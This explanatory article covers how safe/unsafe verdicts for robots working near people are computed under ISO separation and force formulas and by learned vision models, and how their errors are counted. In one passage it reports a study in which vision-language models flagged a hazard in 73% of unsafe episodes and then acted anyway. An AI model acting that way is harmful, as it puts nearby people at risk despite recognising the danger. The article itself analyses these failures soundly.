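# Safe/unsafe verdicts for robots working near people: how they are made, how reliable they are and how operators use them

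## What a safety verdict is and how its errors are counted

A safety verdict labels a situation, or an action that a robot is about to take, as "safe" or "unsafe"; some systems use "go" and "no-go". Software produces these verdicts for robots near people, using either a fixed rule about distance, speed and force or a learned model that interprets camera images. People receive the verdict as a word, a colour or a lamp, and they act on it or ignore it. A verdict is wrong if it labels a dangerous situation "safe" or a harmless one "unsafe".

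Suppose a mobile robot with an arm is lifting cartons off a warehouse shelf as a worker walks towards it. A panel on the robot's side shows the verdict "safe". The worker can walk past, wait or press the stop button. She is the operator, the person who reads the verdict and can start, stop or approach the robot.

### From sensor to decision

A camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) scan the aisle. Software turns their readings into a score, say between 0 and 1, where higher means more dangerous. It then compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the verdict changes. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.31, the panel shows a green "safe", and the worker reads it and decides what to do. The panel doesn't show the score, so the worker sees the same green "safe" whether an approach scored 0.02 or 0.49.

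In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) ran a chain of this kind on recordings from three robots moving among people and obstacles. They used vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Each model received 2 to 32 consecutive camera frames and, in half of the configurations, lidar readings and data on the robot's own motion. It returned a probability for each of three classes ("safe", "potentially unsafe" and "unsafe") and a label, which preserves very little of the input information even with the middle class.

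ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the basic international standard for machine design, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A fair chance of a brushed sleeve and a tiny chance of a crushed hand are different risks, and a single score has to put them on one scale before a threshold can be applied. The draft also assumes that every machine keeps some residual risk, and defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A "safe" verdict therefore means that the score fell on the acceptable side of a threshold someone chose, not that harm is impossible.

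A wrong label can come from a bad score or a badly placed threshold. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) gives an example from outside robotics. A user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, with one picture placing the user above a rail yard and the other on the track. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It correctly scored the track as less safe, but the label changes at 50%, so it labelled both scenes "safe". LFM2.5-VL-3B gave 1.8% and 70.4%, and got both labels right. A threshold between 8.5% and 26.9% would have corrected Qwen3.5-2B's labels for this pair, but no threshold would work for a model that scored the track as safer. The paper adds that these percentages compare "unsafe" with "safe" as the model's possible answers, and are not calibrated probabilities of harm.

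### Advisory verdicts and safety functions

The panel in the aisle informs the worker but does not control the robot. Its output is an advisory verdict, which goes to a person or another program that then decides what to do. Farooq and colleagues envisage their labels supporting a motion planner, a program that can slow or stop the robot. In their study, the models ran only on recordings and did not control a robot.

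A safety function acts without anyone having to read a verdict. On the same robot, a certified scanner may monitor a zone around the base and stop the drives when anything enters it, whatever the panel shows. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk, and DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives the same definition from the European edition of the standard. Such functions must meet a set level of reliability. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists the protective stop as mandatory under the 2025 robot standard and gives the level it must meet. *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article from the robot maker Universal Robots, translates that level as fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The figure applies to the entire function, including any external safety equipment.

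That figure covers breakdowns, such as a relay that sticks or a circuit that fails, but not misjudgements. A working scanner still cannot detect a worker outside its field of view, and a vision-language model can run for a year without a fault and mislabel scenes every day. Reliability in the engineers' sense is therefore separate from accuracy as this section uses the term, and a system needs both.

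The ISO draft puts warning signals in another category, "information for use". Under the draft, these signals should come before the hazardous event, be unambiguous and be distinguishable from other signals. Such measures, according to the draft, reduce risk only when the user carries them out. The draft also prohibits signs and written warnings that read only "Danger", which are similar to a panel that shows a single word.

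In practice, whether a verdict is advice or a safety function depends on how people use it. If the worker watches the arm herself and treats the green word as one more hint, a wrong "safe" has little effect on her risk. If she has stopped watching, which researchers call automation bias, a wrong "safe" raises her risk immediately. That meets ISO's definition of a safety function, so the panel is then serving as one without having met the requirements.

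### Scene, action, installation

The green word may mean that nobody is in danger as things stand, or that nobody would be in danger if the robot carried out a planned action, such as swinging its arm out to the left. The worker cannot tell which from the word alone. The difference matters to her because a robot with its arm folded can be harmless until it moves.

Software cannot judge a planned action from the instruction alone, because the instruction may be harmless in itself. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) presents eleven laboratory and household tasks that each pair a benign instruction with a latent hazard in the scene. It tested six vision-language models on these tasks, in settings that ranged from chat questions about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models flagged the hazard and then acted anyway.

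At the design stage, engineers also judge the safety of a whole installation. Following the procedure in the ISO draft, they first define the limits of the machine's use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide which risks need reducing, and reduce those. The result is a documented claim about the machine, its task and its surroundings over their whole life, and it is not recalculated from moment to moment.

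A robot can be judged safe or unsafe only as part of such an application. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISO 10218-2, treats the robot by itself as partly completed machinery. The application also includes the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. The standard does not use the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. Manufacturing Dive reports the same change in the American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06. Brandt, giving the manufacturer's view, likewise says that a robot on its own cannot be considered safe or unsafe.

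The standard compares a robot that handles a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with one that handles a large harmless load, such as a box of paper tissues. If the same arm carried each load through the warehouse aisle at the same speed and distance from the worker, a verdict calculated from speed and distance would be the same for both, even though the risk to her would differ. The panel's "safe" verdict holds only while the aisle matches the conditions that the engineers assumed when they assessed it.

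### Counting the errors

Suppose the warehouse logs 1,000 approaches to the robot, and a safety engineer later reviews the recordings and decides which were dangerous. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Dangerous in truth | Harmless in truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "unsafe" | 36 (correct warning) | 48 (false alarm) | 84 |
| Verdict "safe" | 4 (false safe) | 912 (correct "safe") | 916 |
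| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A false safe, or miss, is a dangerous situation with the verdict "safe". A false alarm is a harmless situation with the verdict "unsafe". Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of dangerous situations that receive the verdict "unsafe": 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless situations that receive the verdict "safe": 912 of 960, or 95%. Lowering the threshold turns some false safes into correct warnings and some correct "safe" verdicts into false alarms, so an operator of the same system can usually buy sensitivity only with specificity. (Robot makers also use "sensitivity" for something else. In Brandt's article it is the force it takes to make the robot stop.)

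Both measures are calculated down the columns, which group cases by whether they were actually safe or dangerous. A worker who is given a verdict wants to know how often "safe" is right. That rate is calculated along the "safe" row, and it depends on how rare danger is.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the least useful figure here, though it is the one people quote most readily. The panel in the table reaches 94.8%. A system that called every approach safe would reach 96%, because 960 of the 1,000 approaches were harmless, but its sensitivity would be zero.

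Farooq and colleagues report a result close to the sticker's. Given only the longest run of camera frames, the model Qwen2.5-VL labelled 73% of all frames correctly. It recognised 92% of the safe frames and 31% of the potentially unsafe ones, but labelled none of the unsafe frames "unsafe". Unsafe frames made up 4% of the data, so missing all of them lowered the accuracy by only 4 percentage points. The model may have labelled some of them "potentially unsafe", which an operator could reasonably treat as a warning. Anyone who reduces these three classes to the two words on a panel has to decide where "potentially unsafe" belongs, and that decision moves cases from one cell of the table to another.

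The counts also depend on what counts as one case. The table above counts approaches. Farooq and colleagues count 34,912 single frames for their accuracy figures, and a dangerous moment that lasts two seconds can disappear among thousands of uneventful frames. For that reason they score warnings by event as well, and there the timing enters. A warning is of use only if it precedes the event by at least

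T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin,

where the braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and slows by 1 metre per second every second needs one second to brake. With half a second to react and half a second of margin, the warning has to come two seconds ahead. Farooq and colleagues class a later warning as too late, and one that arrives at or after the start of the event as missed. They class a warning as too early if it comes more than a set interval before the required time; they tried intervals from one to five seconds. In a plain two-by-two table a warning half a second before impact looks like a success.

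### What "safe" can mean

To fill in the table, the engineer must know which 40 approaches were dangerous, and for that she must first settle what "safe" was supposed to mean. It has at least four possible meanings, each with its own ground truth, the fact against which she must check the verdict. Under any of them, a "safe" verdict can be correct and the worker can still be harmed.

| "Safe" means | Ground truth | True, and the worker is hurt anyway |
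|---|---|---|
| No person detected | Whether anyone was in the monitored area | She steps round the corner a second later |
| No contact predicted | Whether robot and person touched within the forecast period | The gripper drops a carton on her foot |
| Contact below an injury limit | Force or pressure on the body, against the limit | The load is hot or sharp |
| Rule satisfied | Measured distance or speed, against the rule | The rule assumed a walking pace and she was running |

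"No person detected" is the weakest of these, because it depends on which area the sensor scans. Fismen (2025), in *A beginner's guide to safe human-robot collaboration*, notes that flat-scanning safety lidars on mobile robots typically sit about 20 cm above the floor, so they miss objects 10 cm above the floor, hanging from the roof or sticking out from shelves. Fismen's company sells a competing sensor, but the limitation follows from scanning a single horizontal plane. In the aisle, the panel would stay green if a hand reached out of the shelving at chest height.

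Contact is a firmer criterion, since bodies either touch or they do not, but it can be hard to see. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if a robot is safely separated, already colliding or about to collide. It scores the answers with Macro-F1, an average over the classes that penalises both missed cases and false ones. The best model reached 56%. An expert human who watched the same clips reached only 74%, so an engineer who labels recordings by eye will misclassify some approaches.

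Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, define physical safety in terms of both contact and force. It requires that there be no unwanted contact or, where contact is necessary for the task or can't practically be ruled out, that the forces stay below the thresholds for discomfort or injury. They also consider psychological safety. Their example is a robot that works with a sharp blade near people and stops whenever someone comes too close. It injures nobody, but working next to it can be stressful enough to cause harm over time. None of the four meanings in the table covers psychological safety.

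Rules are the easiest to check and the most arbitrary, as the labels in the study by Farooq and colleagues show. They used different distances for each of three sets of recordings. In the first set, "unsafe" meant contact with a pedestrian or a distance of less than 0.6 m from one, and "safe" began at 1.2 m. In the second, "unsafe" meant less than 0.35 m from an obstacle in front of the robot, and "safe" began at 0.8 m. In the third, "unsafe" meant less than 0.5 m from a pedestrian or obstacle, and "safe" began at 1.2 m. Distances in between were "potentially unsafe". A robot whose nearest obstacle was a person one metre in front of it was therefore safe in the second set and potentially unsafe in the other two. The distances differed because the robots and sensors did, and because those in the second set were based on the size of the robot's base. But the researchers then pooled all three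 sets under the same three labels. They also left the distances out of the instructions to the models, so as not to give away the labelling rule, and described a safe state as one with enough free space and no need to slow down, stop or steer away. The models therefore judged whether the robot had enough space and needed to react, but the researchers marked their answers against distances the models had not been given.

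## Verdicts calculated from distance, speed and force

Farooq and colleagues chose the distances behind their labels by hand, whereas engineers who install industrial robots calculate theirs. In a technique called speed and separation monitoring, the engineers work out how far the worker and the robot could move towards each other before the robot stops, and require at least that much space between them. A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide from the American automation trade association, lists this as one of four techniques in ISO/TS 15066, the ISO specification on robots that share space with people. In the other three, the robot stands still while anyone is in its area (safety-rated monitored stop), follows a person's hand (hand guiding), or may touch people within set limits (power and force limiting).

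### The separation distance, term by term

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving as the worker walks towards it, and a sensor measures the distance between them. While the software processes the measurement, the robot carries on at its old speed; this lasts for the reaction time, Tr. The robot then brakes for the stopping time, Ts. The worker keeps walking throughout, because the calculation gives her no credit for noticing the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the sum from ISO/TS 15066 that covers this case:

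Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The protective separation distance, Sp, is the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace, according to Certifico, a publisher that reproduces the specification's definitions. The verdict is "safe" as long as the measured distance is at least Sp.

The first three terms are distances travelled. Sh is the worker's travel from the moment of measurement, t0, until the robot stands still:

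Sh = ∫ vh(t) dt, from t0 to t0 + Tr + Ts,

where vh is her speed towards the robot. If nothing measures her speed, the engineer puts in 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, and the integral becomes 1.6 × (Tr + Ts). Sr is the robot's travel during the reaction time, which at a constant speed vr is vr × Tr. Ss is the braking distance, the integral of the robot's falling speed over the stopping time.

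The other three terms allow for errors in the measured distance. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. For devices that work with light beams, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) quotes the formula C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the device's detection capability in millimetres. A device with d = 30 adds 128 mm. Zd is the uncertainty in the worker's position, and Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's.

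In this example, a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake. The three allowances total 0.3 metres. The table gives the sum for a system that reacts in 0.1 seconds and for one that takes 0.4 seconds, as a slow vision system might.

| Term | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel, Sh | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
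| Robot's travel before braking, Sr | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 m |
| Braking distance, Ss | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances, C + Zd + Zr | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance, Sp | 1.19 m | 1.97 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds 0.26 m to the required separation, because the worker moves 0.16 m in that time and the robot moves 0.10 m. With the worker 1.5 m away, the fast system's verdict is "safe" and the slow system's is "unsafe", even though conditions in the aisle are the same.

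Sp also depends on the robot's speed. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and about 0.04 m. With the fast sensor, Sp then falls to 0.79 m, so the robot can keep working with the worker a metre away. Himmelsbach and colleagues explain that the specification lets engineers either fix Sp once from worst-case values or recalculate it continuously from the current speeds.

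Other standards calculate distances in much the same way. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, on robot applications, absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066. ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards, has a shorter formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 version as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K × T is again a person's speed multiplied by a time, DDS allows for reaching past the device, and Z covers supplementary factors. The formula leaves out the robot's own travel because engineers measure S from the edge of a hazard zone that already includes everywhere the robot can go.

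These calculations all depend on the assumed human speed. According to DGUV, the 1.6 metres per second figure also applies to sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. A worker running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds that the fast system needs to react and stop, and the robot covers another 0.25 m. If she started 1.19 m away, where the verdict is still "safe", she would reach the robot before it stopped.

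### Slow sensors and missed people

Bricher and Müller calculated these terms for a real arm, a KUKA iiwa, supervised by a depth camera and four kinds of learned model that find people in images. Delay was the largest term, accounting for up to about 1.4 m of separation. At walking pace, that corresponds to nearly 0.9 seconds between the camera capturing an image and the robot slowing down. The robot itself contributed very little, because reading its joint angles took about 3 milliseconds, or 5 mm of travel, and its calculated position was off by roughly a centimetre.

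Up to 4 m from the camera, the models that locate separate body parts placed them to within about 15 cm in depth, but beyond 5 m the error could exceed half a metre. Bricher and Müller set the intrusion distance, C, to zero because one pixel covers less than 9 mm at 4 m and the standard disregards anything under 14 mm. They also left out the braking distance because their system slows the robot rather than stopping it.

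In certain poses, the models did not detect the person at all, and the formula has no term for this. Zd allows for a person being 15 cm from her measured position, but an undetected person has no measured position, so there is no distance to compare with Sp. Unless the system treats a missing detection as a fault, it will register the aisle as empty and return a verdict of "safe".

An ordinary laser scanner avoids part of this problem because it does not have to recognise anything. It reacts the same way to a worker, a pallet or a driverless vehicle in its field of view. Himmelsbach and colleagues think this wastes robot time, since hitting a vehicle costs money but injures nobody. They propose a shorter separation distance for objects that are not human, and tested thermal cameras for distinguishing people from objects. The cameras could detect a person up to 4 m away, although clothes,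 helmets and goggles weaken the signal. By their estimate, a pressure-sensitive floor would not be enough, because a worker puts 25 to 60 kg on each foot and a vehicle puts 50 to 200 kg on each wheel, and these ranges overlap.

The proposal would remove some false alarms, but it would also allow a kind of false "safe" verdict that the original rule cannot produce. If the software mistakes a worker in an insulated jacket for a vehicle, it applies the shorter distance to her. Reducing false alarms this way is therefore worthwhile only where the classification is about as dependable as the scanner it modifies.

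Some sensors have too short a range for this method. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a capacitive skin for robot arms that detects an obstacle only 2 to 5 cm away. At 1.6 metres per second, a person crosses 5 cm in about 0.03 seconds, before most robots could react. An arm with such a skin has to move slowly enough that a touch does no harm.

### When the robot may touch people

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person but limits how hard the contact can be. The engineer predicts the force and pressure of a collision and compares them with the limits for the part of the body that the robot would hit. The verdict is "safe" if both are within the limits, regardless of how likely a collision is.

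ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact, and Certifico reproduces the distinction. In transient contact, the body part can recoil from the moving robot, while in quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp it against something, such as a shelf. The two need different limits because a clamped hand cannot move away and the force on it persists.

For a transient contact, a simple model treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. The energy of the collision, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, which holds F²/2k at its peak force F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

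v_max = F_max / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R,

where m_H is the moving mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. With invented round numbers, a limit of 200 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and a combined mass μ of 4 kg give 0.5 metres per second. If μ is only 1 kg, as it might be for a hand that is free to move, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second.

Pressure needs a separate check. A force of 200 newtons produces a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre over an area of 4 square centimetres, but 400 on an edge of half a square centimetre. Changing the gripper can therefore make a safe speed unsafe even if the force stays the same.

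Bricher and Müller measured the forces by driving the arm into a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds. They set the controller to stop the robot when the external torque at any joint passed 20 newton metres. Force largely determined the permissible speed for movements towards a person, but pressure also mattered for downward movements, which can squeeze a body part. They then derived a maximum speed for each body region, using the stricter limits for clamped contact.

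Bricher and Müller write that in most installations, engineers make this assessment before the plant starts running and hold the robot to the lowest permissible speed across the whole workspace. Their own system lets the arm move at up to 1.6 metres per second while people are far away and slows it to a speed at which contact is tolerable when someone comes close. On a task of tightening three screws, their best model cut the cycle time by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner, and by up to 35% compared with constant low speed. The test involved one person and one task, with no statistical analysis, and they describe the system as an uncertified feasibility study.

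### Checking each movement before it starts

The rules so far assess the scene at the moment of measurement. A controller can also check the robot's next movement and start it only if it is proven safe. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues built such a controller and studied how people responded to it.

While the robot carries out one short step, the controller plans the next step and a stop to follow it. It calculates the whole volume that the robot could sweep during both. It also calculates everywhere the person could be by then, by wrapping their hands, arms and torso in simple rounded shapes and enlarging these at 2.0 metres per second in every direction. If the two volumes do not overlap, the step is safe and the robot takes it. If they overlap, the robot carries out the stop verified one step earlier. The robot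 therefore always has a proven way to stop. It also stops if a sensor fails or the system is not certain that it has detected everyone nearby.

This guarantee is mathematical and holds only if the person moves no faster than 2.0 metres per second and the measurements are accurate and fast. In the study, the measurements came from a motion-capture system whose markers the participants wore, with a total delay of 12 milliseconds. Pereira and colleagues warn that delays of more than some tens of milliseconds make the robot more cautious, and that at some point another technique is preferable. The guarantee also covers only collisions with a moving robot, so a person can still walk into one that has stopped.

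The study compared this controller with a static zone, a virtual cage around the robot's workspace with a margin of 0.372 m (2.0 metres per second multiplied by 0.186 seconds of delay and stopping time). The robot stopped whenever a marker was inside the cage. The 28 participants, who had little or no experience with robots, assembled a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces lay at the robot's base, so they had to keep reaching into its workspace. Fifteen worked with the verifying controller and 13 with the static zone, in twelve trials spread over three days.

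With the verifying controller, the robot stood idle for a median of 36.2 seconds per trial, against 56.6 seconds with the static zone, a reduction of 36%. The people were not significantly faster or slower. Much of the difference came from false alarms, when someone was inside the cage but the robot would have stopped before reaching them. Both methods assume the same worst-case speed, so the verifying controller achieved its higher specificity by calculating more precisely, without accepting more risk.

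After the first trial, the two groups of participants felt equally safe. After twelve, both felt safer than at the start, but those with the static zone felt significantly safer than those with the verifying controller. Six of the 15 people in the verifying group said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of 13 in the other group. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the static zone felt safer because the robot stopped earlier and further away. They also suggest using lights or a display to show when the robot is slowing down for someone. The signal would need smoothing, because at middle distances the controller's verdict alternates constantly between "safe" and "unsafe", and a lamp wired directly to it would flicker. The robot itself moves at a steady reduced speed because its acceleration limits even out these changes.

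### A personal parameter for perceived safety

A model from 2025 tries to put this difference in feeling into the calculation. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, score each moment between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe) with the index

GSI = [(d − (s · v²/2A + D_min)) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ,

and cut off any value outside that range. Here d is the distance, v the speed at which robot and person approach each other, A the robot's maximum deceleration and s a sign that depends on whether they are approaching or separating. D_min and D_max are distances from research on personal space, for example 0.46 m and 3.7 m. The exponent ρ is the personal parameter: at the same distance and speed, a higher ρ gives a lower score.

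If a person is 2 m from a robot that approaches at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², the score is 0.44 with ρ = 1. With the two exponents from the study, it is 0.79 (ρ = 0.29) and 0.09 (ρ = 2.87). If a panel's label changed at 0.5, the same approach would be labelled safe for one person and unsafe for another.

The 61 participants met a robot in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty stood by as it passed, and 31 played casualties whom it picked up and carried. The robot ran with ρ fixed at 1, and the researchers afterwards fitted ρ to each person's answers about how safe the robot's approach had felt. The average fitted value was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, with a maximum of 2.87.

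Pandey and colleagues read the low values of ρ as a sign that casualties felt safer and tolerated the robot at close range, but casualties rated their overall safety lower than bystanders did (4.2 versus 5.5 out of 7). ρ is more likely low because the robot came so close to the casualties that the formula needed a strong upward correction to match even their moderate ratings. The index also conflicts with the ratings on repeated exposure. The casualties' index fell from 0.88 in the first trial to 0.83 in the second, which the paper reports as a loss of perceived safety, but their direct ratings of safety rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5.

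The parameter may still be useful for keeping a robot farther from people who are uneasy. Using it to let the robot come closer to people who are at ease is riskier, because the index includes a braking distance but no reaction time, and a person's ease does not shorten the distance the robot needs to stop. A low ρ should therefore never bring the robot closer than Sp.

### What a performance level covers

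A correct formula protects people only if the equipment that applies it works. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e, by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Brandt's figure of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours is the upper limit for level d. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the function from working when needed, for example if the robot's motors stay powered after the scanner detects a person. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily is expensive but counts as safe.

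One robot running continuously would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would take three months, so level d would allow up to four dangerous failures a year across the fleet. Engineers estimate the rate from how long the components last, how many of their faults the system detects automatically, and how likely a single cause is to disable two channels at once. Bricher and Müller add that, under these standards, the separation formula must use the worst-case reaction time, including hardware faults and communication delays.

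That estimate does not cover how well a sensor recognises people. Suppose a worker approaches a robot ten times an hour, and a camera system fails to detect her in one approach out of 10,000, a sensitivity of 99.99%. It then misses her once every 1,000 hours on average, a thousand times as often as the limit for level d allows, even though no component has failed. Most of these misses would be harmless, because the worker would stop or the robot would be moving elsewhere.

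Bricher and Müller suggest using the measured share of failed detections to estimate the reliability figures that ISO 13849-1 requires. This is doubtful. Component failures occur more or less at random, so a second channel usually still works when the first has failed. A model that does not recognise a crouching worker, however, is likely to miss her every time she crouches that way, and a second copy of the model will miss her too. The share of failed detections also depends on which poses the testers happened to choose.

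### Current standards and law

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (October 2024) is the final draft of Part 1. The new edition sets out functional-safety requirements in more detail than the 2011 edition, divides robots into two classes with corresponding requirements and test methods, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

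ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as BSI points out, so it addresses only part of the hazard in the warehouse aisle. A separate ISO working draft, ISO 26058-1, covers industrial mobile robots that stay upright without active balancing. Another project, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels.

The separation formula assumes that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. That assumption can fail for robots that have to balance, because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If it toppled stiffly, its head would land about 1.6 m from its feet, which is further than the 1.19 m separation distance in the example above. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore injure someone standing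 at that distance.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told a conference that publication of ISO 25785-1 was planned for about May 2028. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not homes or robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard.

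In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Annex I, Part A, of the regulation lists products that manufacturers must submit to an independent body for assessment. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. It is debatable whether this wording covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, since it no longer evolves after sale. This entry applies only to safety functions, so it may require independent assessment of a camera model that stops the robot, but not of the same model connected only to the panel in the aisle, even if the worker relies on the panel just as much.

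## How learned models produce a verdict

The separation formula needs a measured distance, but a camera supplies only pixels, so learned models are used to interpret the image. A detector may only locate the worker and leave the verdict to a fixed rule, while a large reasoning model may assess the whole scene and stop the robot. The more of this work the model does, the harder it is for an engineer to find out what a "safe" verdict is based on.

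### A detector with a distance rule

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a system called S2DeMa ("safe sensing and decision making") that uses learning only to find the robot and the people near it. The University of York publishes their guidance, *Monitoring RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems).

A camera above a work cell looks down on a robot arm and one operator. Each image goes to Mask R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects, classifies them and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, round each. Software converts the boxes from pixels into positions in the cell and calculates the area A where the operator's box overlaps the robot's. Two thresholds, S and D, turn that area into a verdict:

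- "safe" if A does not exceed S
- "potential" if A lies between S and D
- "dangerous" if A exceeds D

In the test cell, S is 0 and D is 10 pixels. Ten pixels is a patch of roughly 3 by 3 in a 1,920 by 1,080 image, so the verdict changes from "safe" to "dangerous" almost as soon as an operator reaches towards the arm.

The rule does not account for speed, reaction time or braking distance, although Wang and colleagues call these settings rather conservative. It labels an operator "safe" when their box ends just short of the robot's, even if the two are moving towards each other. The only margin allows for camera error. The researchers calibrated the camera five times, put the uncertainty in position at 5 cm, and enlarged the boxes by 5, 10 or 15 cm for confidence levels of 68%, 95% and 99.7%. Even with the widest margin on both boxes, the verdict is "safe" from a gap of about 30 cm, whereas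 the separation formula required 1.19 m for the warehouse robot with the fast sensor.

Boxes also cause false alarms. A rectangle around an arm that stretches diagonally across the cell includes a lot of empty floor. A view from above also ignores height, so a hand well below the arm counts as an overlap. Wang and colleagues show that the network can also detect the robot's base, shoulder, elbow and wrist separately, which would allow tighter boxes.

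The more dangerous error is a missed person. S2DeMa discards any detection with less than 80% confidence. Wang and colleagues introduce this threshold to ensure safety, but it makes the system more likely to miss people. If the network classifies a shape as an operator with 79% confidence, the software drops the box, finds no overlap and returns "safe". Raising the threshold would cause more misses. An engineer who worries about misses would lower it for people and accept that the robot sometimes stops because the network mistakes a coat on a chair for a person.

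The guidance relies on the video stream to make up for missed detections, since at 30 frames a second the network may detect a person in the next image. This does not help with viewpoints that the network handles badly, and its training set makes such weaknesses likely. The set contains about 29,000 simulated images and 3,000 real ones. The 2,000 real images of people come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, few of which show people from ceiling height. Wang and colleagues state that the approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

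### A vision-language model that chooses a label

S2DeMa has a rule that an engineer can read. With a vision-language model, the engineer instead writes a question in ordinary language, and the verdict is one of the permitted answers. Farooq and colleagues used three such models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, without training them further for the task. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is a robot safety monitor, that the frames run from oldest to newest and that the last one shows the present. They then define the three labels. When they also give the model lidar and motion data, they include an estimate of how the robot would stop.

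The label comes with probabilities because of the way these models generate text. A model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it calculates a number z for every token in its vocabulary. A higher number makes that token more likely to come next. To read a verdict, software can take the numbers for the permitted labels and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function:

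p(label) = exp(z_label) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_potentially unsafe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

Suppose the three numbers are 2, 1 and −1. The probabilities are then 71% for "safe", 26% for "potentially unsafe" and 4% for "unsafe" (rounding takes the total to 101%). If the system chooses the label with the highest probability, the verdict is "safe". An engineer could instead set the panel to warn whenever the probability of "safe" is below 80%, and the same numbers would produce a warning.

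The division always makes the three values add up to one. Even if the model had assigned almost all of its probability to some other reply, such as a remark that the picture is too dark, the split between the three labels would still look confident. The software can return "cannot tell" only if the prompt offers it as an answer.

Label definitions affect the result as much as the images do. The prompt from Farooq and colleagues defines "unsafe" as contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision. A warning is of little use by then, so they treat "potentially unsafe" as the warning signal when they measure timing. The narrow definition may partly explain why the models hardly ever chose "unsafe", though Farooq and colleagues point to blur, obstructed views and rapid camera motion at the moment of contact.

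Wang and Xu's prompt defines the labels differently, offering three answers for a four-legged robot: normal navigation with no collision, contact with walls or objects, and contact with a person. A robot that passes 5 cm from a worker without touching them counts as "safe operation" here, but Farooq and colleagues' definitions would make it "unsafe" because of extreme proximity. Two models could therefore describe the scene equally well and return opposite verdicts.

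Wang and Xu also require the model, before it answers, to estimate the distance between robot and person at each time step, state whether the gap is closing, explain why, and mark any step at which they touch. An engineer can check whether these details agree with the answer. The distance is measured from the centre of the robot's body, which is about a metre long, so an estimate of 0.3 m to someone straight ahead contradicts the answer "no collision". However, the distances are still the model's own estimates, so its answers can agree with each other and still be wrong.

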